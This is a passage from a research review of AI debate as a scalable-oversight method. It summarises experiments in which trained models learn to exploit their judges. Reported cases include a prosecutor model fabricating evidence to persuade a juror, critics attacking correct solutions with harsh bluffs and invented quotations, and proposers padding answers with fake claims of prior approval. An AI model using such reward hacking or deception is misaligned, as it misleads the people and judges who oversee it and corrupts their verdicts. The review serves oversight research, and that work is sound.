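### Debaters stronger than their judge

The debaters and the judge can also be unequal. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied this with four games in which an overseer tries to catch or resist a system that may be more capable. In the debate game, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge is the overseer. The researchers tested 13 models as debaters and as judges, using 20 questions from each of four datasets.

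The researchers fitted two ratings for each model, one as a judge and one as a debater, and compared them with its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, which they used to measure general ability. On three of the four datasets, more capable models were better judges, but judges were no less accurate when these models debated. On the fourth, neither rating changed much with general ability.

Debater ratings should stay flat if a stronger model improves both sides of the debate about equally. Engels and colleagues call the flat rating promising because a specialized judge might remain effective with extremely persuasive debaters. But the result only covers debaters of equal strength, so it doesn't show whether a strong dishonest debater could easily defeat a weaker honest one.

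They also estimated how often oversight would succeed as the gap in general ability grows. They allowed for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next, and chose the number of steps that works best. With a total gap of 400 Elo points, the estimated success rate is 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other three games.

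Elasky and colleagues cite this comparison as showing that debate had the highest success rate of the four games. This is true, but they leave out the different baselines, which make debate's lead much less impressive than it looks. A judge who tosses a coin is right 50% of the time, whereas a random player in the other games almost never wins. As the gap widens, the estimate for debate falls towards 50%, the point at which the judge contributes nothing.

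The estimate is also an extrapolation, because the models in the debate experiment span 274 points of general ability and none of the debates had a gap of 400. And because the debaters' ratings barely depend on their ability, the result mostly reflects how much worse a less capable judge is. It gives no information about the effect of a gap between honest and dishonest debaters.

### The missing experiment

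No study through 2026 appears to vary the number of drafts separately for the honest and dishonest sides and report judge accuracy for each combination. The grid below illustrates such an experiment with invented numbers. It assumes that the honest side starts 200 Elo points ahead and that either side gains 100 points from four drafts and 200 from sixteen.

| | Dishonest side: 1 draft | 4 drafts | 16 drafts |
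|---|---|---|---|
| **Honest side: 1 draft** | 76% | 64% | 50% |
| **4 drafts** | 85% | 76% | 64% |
| **16 drafts** | 91% | 85% | 76% |

Experiments with equal budgets measure only the three cells on the diagonal, where accuracy in this example is always 76%. Accuracy elsewhere in the grid ranges from 50% to 91%, so someone who saw only the diagonal might wrongly conclude that optimization makes no difference to the judge. The match between GPT-3.5-Turbo with 16 drafts and with one gives the 55-point difference between two opposite corners, but not the value of either.

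A full grid would show how many drafts the honest side needs to offset a given number of drafts on the dishonest side. This matters even to developers who always give both sides the same number of drafts, because a model that argues for falsehoods without reluctance may perform like today's dishonest debaters do when given many more drafts. The cells to the right of the diagonal, where the dishonest side has more drafts, therefore give a rough idea of how debates with such a model would go.

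The grid would also test predictions from theory. In doubly-efficient debate, extra computing power is guaranteed not to help the dishonest side once the honest side has enough to write out its argument. If ordinary debates behaved that way, accuracy in the lower rows would stop falling towards the right. Prover–estimator debate has a weaker guarantee, which *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* summarizes as letting honest debaters win with resources comparable to their opponents'. A steep fall to the right of the diagonal would be compatible with that guarantee.

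The experiment would not be expensive. With 300 questions, opening statements only and up to 64 drafts per side for each question, a researcher would need 38,400 drafts. Testing four budgets for each side would give 16 cells. Judging every question in both orders in each cell would take 9,600 verdicts, fewer than half the number of debates in the tournament by Khan and colleagues. Each cell would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, but comparisons between cells would be more precise because all the cells share questions.

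The grid would be easier to interpret if a different model from the judge scored the drafts, so that the larger budget doesn't mainly select drafts that suit one judge. The researcher should count concessions separately, so that a dishonest side that has only stopped conceding doesn't look more skilful. Running the grid with an untrained judge and again with one trained on correct answers would show whether training makes a judge less sensitive to skill or just more accurate overall.

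Arcadia Alignment's existing data could show, on a small scale, how often the judge in a proposer–critic debate reaches the correct verdict at each pair of honest and dishonest budgets. Each solution is labelled right or wrong. When it is right, the rebuttal budget belongs to the honest side and the critique budget to the dishonest side, and when it is wrong, the two are reversed. The stored scores could be sorted by this label without generating any new arguments, although with 28 questions the margins of error would be wide.

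## Does reinforcement learning teach better arguments or judge exploitation?

On a pessimistic view of debate training, any reward for persuading a fixed judge eventually teaches a model to exploit that judge. Because the judge's weights never change, it keeps making the same kinds of mistakes, and training reinforces any behaviour that earns reward through them. Debaters may improve their arguments first, while that is the easiest way to win, but once they are near the limit of their ability, further reward comes mainly from the judge's mistakes. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael calls it well documented that training on human feedback can encourage models to mislead their evaluators.

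In debate, however, the reward for a wrong solution depends on the critic as well as the judge. Even if the judge is fixed, that reward falls once the critic learns to expose the error. The pessimistic view is therefore most likely to be right when a model has no opponent, but it could still be right about debate if the critic also learns to exploit the judge.

### Persuasion trained without an opponent

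In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on grade-school mathematics, using the model's own verdicts as the reward. The model wrote several answers to each question and judged them without seeing the correct answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then made the accepted answers more likely. Zhou calls this self-play, although no copy of the model argues against another. On 1,319 test questions, the judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%.

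Accuracy was so low because Zhou suppressed the model's step-by-step reasoning, which left many errors for the judge to miss. The amount of room matters, as a short formula shows. Let *a* be the share of answers that are correct, *f* the share of wrong answers the judge approves, and *m* the share of correct answers it rejects. The gap between the approval rate and the true accuracy is

(1 − *a*)*f* − *a*·*m*,

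which can't exceed 1 − *a*. With 20% accuracy the ceiling is 80 percentage points, and training pushed the gap to 73.5. When Zhou let the model reason first, it started out 84% accurate and the gap after training was only 9 points. So exploitation is a small problem on tasks a model has nearly mastered, and a large one on tasks at the edge of its ability, where people most need oversight.

Zhou also ran the same training with a reward for matching the correct answer, and the gap did not grow, so rewarding the judge's verdicts was what had widened it. With a Gemma model in place of Qwen3, exploitation appeared in only three of five runs, where approval rose without any gain in accuracy. Approval did not rise in the other two.

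Requiring the judge to write down its own answer before making any comparison nearly eliminated the problem. In Zhou's test, the judge then approved 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was only told to recompute the answer before deciding. But this judge could solve 93% of the problems by itself. On programming problems, the same change made a weaker judge slightly worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. The change is therefore least useful on questions the judge can't answer by itself, which are the ones debate is meant for.

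*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that is more like a one-sided debate. A model plays the prosecutor in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. It argues from a fixed list of evidence, and nobody speaks for the defence. A second model plays the juror and reports a probability of conviction after each of three speeches. The prosecutor's reward is the rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

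After 100 training steps, the prosecutor was far more persuasive. A 4-billion-parameter prosecutor moved a stubborn juror, who starts at 10%, up by 49 percentage points before training and 86 after, close to the maximum of 90. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Fabrication rose less with a neutral juror, who starts at 50%. The trained models also fabricated more when they played a house seller or a nutritionist, roles they had not trained for.

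Wei and colleagues compared 8,800 arguments, allowing for differences between cases and prompts. Fabrication, distortion of real evidence and pressure on the juror were all associated with higher probabilities of conviction, but so were logical appeals. Any tactic that moved the juror earned equal reward, whether or not it was honest, and fabrication was evidently easy to learn.

The prosecutor didn't always recognize its claims as false. When the researchers asked it about particular fabrications, later versions of the model mistook more of them for real evidence than earlier versions did. Further training made the model almost perfect at identifying fabrications, yet it used misleading tactics about as often as before. Penalizing such tactics directly worked better, cutting the number of misaligned tactics per trial by 57% for the smaller model, but its persuasiveness also improved much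 less. In a debate, an opponent could impose a similar penalty by exposing false claims, if the judge accepts the opponent's correct objections.

People can also become less well informed when a model selects for persuasiveness. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), models discussed politics with 76,977 people in the UK. One method was a form of best-of-N, not reinforcement learning. A model trained to predict changes of opinion picked the most promising of 12 or 20 candidate replies. With open-source models, this method moved opinions by an extra 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

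However, the false claims may have been a by-product that did not itself make the replies more persuasive. Selection favoured replies with more factual claims, and these claims persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all their conditions, false claims did not predict persuasiveness once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

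Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, offer some evidence that training teaches more than the weaknesses of one listener. They trained a small Llama model to change the opinions of a larger Llama model, measured on a seven-point scale. Training raised the average shift in three-round conversations from 0.21 to 0.38 points. It also raised the shift for two models not used in training, from 1.34 to 1.67 for a Mistral model and from 0.80 to 0.86 for a Qwen model. Cheng and You conclude that the persuader didn't purely learn to exploit its training partner.

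That conclusion is reasonable, but persuading new listeners doesn't show that the arguments are sound. The wrong answers in Zhou's experiment also became more convincing to judges from other model families. A Llama judge approved 48% of wrong answers before training and 57% after, and a Gemma judge's approval rate rose from 76% to 92%. A tactic that works on several models may be a good argument, or it may exploit a weakness they share, and only checking against the truth can show which.

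### Critics that attack correct solutions

Wells and colleagues tested whether adding an opponent solves this problem. Their debaters are copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, their judge is the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, and the questions come from the harder levels of a competition mathematics dataset. In the shorter debate, the proposer gives a solution and the critic responds. In the longer one, each then speaks once more. For comparison, they trained one proposer with no critic and another rewarded for correct answers.

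Proposer accuracy rose in every condition. With the weak judge, the two debate versions ended with accuracy between that of the proposer with no critic and that of the proposer rewarded for correct answers, as the researchers had hoped. With a judge as capable as the debaters, final accuracy was similar across conditions, probably because that judge was almost always right from the start.

However, the weak judge's verdicts in the longer version became far less accurate after about 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The transcripts show that this happened because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, whether or not it had found an error. Sometimes the critic called the solution correct in its first message and attacked it in its last.

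Two features of the game encourage this behaviour. The critic is rewarded when the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one, so it has no reason to admit that a solution is correct. The critic also speaks last, so the proposer can't answer its final criticism. Wells and colleagues suggest penalizing the critic when the proposer can show that a criticism is baseless, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time. They don't know whether such changes would be enough or whether subtler problems would then appear.

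The proposer kept improving while its judge deteriorated, and an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that 80 of 100 solutions are correct. At first, the judge accepts 90% of the correct solutions and 40% of the wrong ones, so 84 of its verdicts are right. Later, it accepts 30% of the correct solutions and 10% of the wrong ones, so only 42 are right. Wells and colleagues compare each solution's reward with the average for eight attempts at the same question, so a judge that becomes harsher towards everything changes little. The proposer learns from the difference between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong solutions, which has shrunk from 50 points to 20 but still favours correct ones.

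If people only use the proposer's answers, a critic that misleads the judge may therefore do limited harm. It would do serious harm if training continued until the difference disappeared, or if people relied on the judge's verdicts or the critic's reviews. The evidence for the accuracy gain is also preliminary, because the main results come from a single training run per condition and the researchers put more work into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the proposer with no critic.

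### A judge that stays reliable

The 2026 experiments by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind led to a more optimistic conclusion. They compared a proposer trained alone with one trained together with a critic, and used a third proposer, trained on correct answers, as an approximate upper limit.

| What determines the proposer's reward | Peak accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|
| The judge's votes, with no critic | 72.6% |
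| The judge's votes after a critique | 74.7% |
| The correct answer | 77.3% |

Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last rows. The researchers estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge this is overconfident because they count repeated attempts at the same question as independent.

They consider the lasting accuracy more important. Without a critic, accuracy peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising, but with one, accuracy stayed near its peak for many more steps. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method whose accuracy later falls is risky even if its best result is good.

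To track the judge, Kenton and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely the verdicts follow the truth. Let *TP* and *TN* be the numbers of correct solutions accepted and wrong ones rejected, and *FP* and *FN* the numbers of wrong solutions accepted and correct ones rejected. The coefficient is

(*TP*·*TN* − *FP*·*FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)).

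The coefficient equals 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. In the invented example of the judge that became harsher, it falls from 0.50 to 0.18. Unlike plain accuracy, it doesn't reward a judge for approving everything when most solutions are right. The coefficient fell steadily when the proposer trained alone and kept its value much longer when the proposer trained with a critic.

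The proposer that trained alone learned to exploit the judge in an obvious way, by padding its solutions with comments that read as if a judge or an opponent had already approved them. At 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and by the 60% point almost all did. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

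One of these solutions answers a problem about a secretary who always types the top letter on a pile. Nine letters arrive in order during the day, the eighth is typed before lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The proposer got 128 by assuming that the ninth letter arrives next and is typed first. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may already have typed the ninth letter, or it may arrive at any point during the afternoon. The proposer wrote many times that its logic was sound, and the judge accepted the assumption without checking it.

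A critic can catch this kind of mistake. In a debate about two thirds of the way through training, the proposer claimed that the smallest possible value of an expression was about 15.86. The critic correctly explained, in fewer than 100 words, that no positive numbers give that value, and the judge ruled against the proposer. The true minimum is about 15.97.

Not all of the learned criticism was this good. Critics often pointed to steps the proposer had skipped, but they also complained about ambiguous wording in the question. Those complaints sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes, but rarely a majority. Early in training, critics often conceded that a solution was correct, and by the end they hardly ever did. Critics told to confirm correct solutions ended up as adversarial as those told to argue against every solution. Instructions that allow a critic to agree therefore have little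 effect if it is rewarded only for disagreeing.

### Limits on the critic and extra rounds

These results depended on the word limits that kept critics from winning almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training leads players to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words led to similar accuracy, although critics with 150 words were more aggressive and occasionally dominated.

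Other attempts to protect the judge failed. The proposer learned to exploit the judge faster than before when the judge compared two solutions side by side. When the proposer had to break its solution into short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

The researchers also weakened the judge by removing most of its reasoning. Its verdicts were most stable when the proposer could reply to the critic, less stable with a critique alone, and least stable with no critic. With a reply, the proposer was nearly as accurate as it was with the normal judge and a single critique. The extra round did not help the normal judge because its verdicts were already stable.

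With the weakened judge, critics mostly bluffed, inventing quotations or falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the question. Proposers replied with accusations and text in capital letters. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics after a reply than after a critique alone. An exchange between two unreliable debaters can be more useful than a single unreliable message because each debater has an incentive to dispute the other's false claims.

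### Instructions to mislead

In another test, Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to hide an error in its solution and give a wrong answer. Accuracy started much lower but reached a similar peak. The proposer had learned to ignore the instruction, apparently because it could win more easily by solving the problem than by defending a deliberate mistake. Learning this took about 20% of training when the proposer worked alone with the weakened judge.

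The researchers also told the critic to steer the judge towards the wrong verdict. With the weakened judge, that critic kept inventing errors throughout training, and the judge did worse than in ordinary debates, though the proposer still became about as accurate. The difference between the two roles makes sense, because the critic's reward already encourages it to attack correct solutions. Giving wrong answers lowers the proposer's reward, so training removes that behaviour even when the proposer is instructed to do it.

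This is encouraging evidence about the proposer, but Kenton and colleagues call it a relatively mild test. A prompt is a shallow way to make a model deceptive. They leave tests of models that learned to deceive during training to future work.

### Why the two teams reached different conclusions

Kenton and colleagues report less judge exploitation with debate, while Wells and colleagues report that it increased during training. Their experiments differ in several ways.

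| | Wells and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Gemini 2.5 Flash class |
| Weaker judge | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Questions | Harder part of a standard set | Similar to an elite school competition |
| Limit on each critique | 768 tokens (about 550 words) | 50 to 150 words |
| Last speaker | Critic | Critic, or proposer in the longer version |
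| Proposer accuracy | Rose | Rose |
| Judge's verdicts | Became less reliable | Stayed reliable for much longer |

Kenton and colleagues emphasize the difficulty of the questions. They think that the Qwen model had nearly mastered its questions before training, and that Wells and colleagues therefore had to handicap it by limiting its reasoning. In Kenton and colleagues' own experiment, the debaters still had plenty to learn about solving problems and criticizing solutions. Easy questions could also give a critic little practice at finding real errors. If 95% of solutions are correct, a critic that always attacks will nearly always be attacking good work. At the start of the DeepMind experiment, more than a third of the solutions contained an error.

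Judge strength and critique length are better supported explanations, because Kenton and colleagues varied both within their own experiment. A weaker judge and longer critiques both brought their results closer to those of Wells and colleagues. Speaking last can't be the whole explanation, because the critic also speaks last in the main DeepMind experiment. It probably matters most when the judge is too weak to check the final accusation.

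The two teams therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that an unrestrained critic learns to exploit the judge, and that proposers became more accurate anyway. The DeepMind experiment shows that exploitation isn't inevitable over the length of training they tried. But it doesn't show how long the judge would resist exploitation by a much stronger debater, since the judge could solve about 67% of the problems alone, only about 8 points below the proposer's peak.

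What reinforcement learning teaches could also differ for tasks with no clear right answer. Kenton and colleagues point out that people want a coding agent to write maintainable code, not only code that passes its tests. A critic can decisively refute a false step in a proof, but a judge may find it much harder to tell whether a complaint about maintainability is fair.

### Knowing the truth and convincing the judge

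Even a critic trained to help the judge may struggle to do so. Kenton and colleagues tested this by freezing the proposer and using the correct answers to train only the critic. One version rewarded the critic for correctly saying whether a solution was right, and the critic learned to do this well. The other rewarded it when the judge reached the right verdict, and it improved only slowly.

The model could therefore learn to recognize the truth more easily than to convince the judge of it. The researchers suggest that the judge may have stuck too firmly to its first impression, or that its votes may have been too noisy for the critic to learn from. The judge also had to decide whether the final answer was correct, not whether the reasoning was, so even if a critic proved that one step was wrong, the judge would still have to work out whether the answer was right anyway.

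This result suggests a limit to what better arguments can achieve with a fixed judge. If sound criticism often fails to change the verdict, training rewards it less and favors any tactic that does change the verdict. Training the judge might help, as it did in Anthropic's 2023 experiments, but that requires some questions with known answers.

### An attempt to train prover–estimator debate

Prover–estimator debate is meant to remove some of the rewards for misleading arguments. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train it with small Llama models on QuALITY questions. They updated the estimator in every iteration and the prover in every fifth, since Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise updating the estimator more often. Stronger models checked the final subclaims and supplied the estimator's training labels.

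Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60%, and in a sample transcript its probabilities stayed near 50% even though it could read the story. The prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Its average reward stayed negative or close to zero, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's. Larger models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, did no better.

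Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural and not just a matter of scale, because training may be unable to find a good strategy even if one exists in theory. That is a fair warning, but their experiment can't show whether the cause was structure or scale. The prover was updated only once every five iterations, or 20 times in 100 iterations, and the researchers list small models, shallow debates and noisy labels as limitations. They also say the result doesn't refute the theory. Since the prover hardly changed, the experiment provides little evidence about whether a well-trained prover would argue honestly or learn to exploit the estimator.

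### Does best-of-N predict what training will do?

The main objection to using best-of-N to preview training is that it can miss tactics the model rarely produces. If a tactic appears in one of every 10,000 drafts, best-of-16 will select it at most 0.16% of the time, however strongly the judge favors it, so an experimenter could run hundreds of debates without seeing it.

Training can make the same tactic common. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. Under that penalty, the ideal result multiplies the probability of each output by

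*e*^(*r*/β)

and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Here *r* is the output's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the rare tactic earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. With β = 0.1, its odds rise by a factor of about 22,000, and it goes from one draft in 10,000 to 69% of them.

The model first has to produce the tactic by chance, but a training run gives it many chances to do so. Wells and colleagues generate 512 debates in each step, or about 51,000 over 100 steps. A tactic that appears in one of every 10,000 debates would appear about five times even if its frequency never changed. Each time the tactic succeeds, training makes it a little more likely in later steps.

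Kenton and colleagues found signs that tactics for exploiting the judge carry over to new questions. They compared proposers' performance on training questions and new ones. A proposer trained on correct answers did much better on the training questions, while one trained on the judge's votes earned much more similar rewards on both sets. When the number of training questions was cut to a fifth, the gap widened far more for the proposer trained on correct answers. The researchers think this is because mathematical skill is partly specific to a question, while a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions.

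Defenders of best-of-N reply that it approximates a moderate amount of training well. The formula supports them for moderate training, but the two methods diverge when training goes further. With a much stronger penalty of β = 0.36, the odds of the rare tactic rise only about sixteenfold, which is also the most that best-of-16 can raise them.

Best-of-N can reveal some kinds of exploitation. When Zhou used it on programming problems, without any training, the gap between the judge's approval rate and the true success rate grew from 20 percentage points with one draft to 59 with 16, while the share of selected programs that passed their tests barely changed, from 27% to 29%. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a common pattern in which true performance first rises with the number of drafts and then falls. According to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025),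 true performance can fall from the start if the scoring model is poor enough. A bad result under best-of-N is therefore a useful warning about training.

A good result is less reassuring, as the evidence about critics shows. In Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N experiments, an unoptimized critic seemed about as useful as an optimized one. In preliminary training runs by Kenton and colleagues, however, a proposer that faced a critic with frozen weights did no better than one with no critic. They conclude that training the critic alongside the proposer is essential. These findings could both be right, because best-of-N keeps the proposer close to its original behaviour, which an ordinary critic may be able to handle. Over a long training run, the proposer can learn what a frozen critic misses. But the frozen critics were different models from the proposer, which could explain some of the difference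 between the findings.

None of the 2026 studies uses the same debaters, judge and questions to compare best-of-N with training. A team that has already trained a debater could do this with fairly little extra work. It could list the tactics that became common during training, then search thousands of drafts from the original model for each one. Best-of-N could have predicted the tactics that appear in those drafts. If the most damaging tactics were missing, best-of-N would be a poor way to test whether training is safe, even if it predicted the change in accuracy well.
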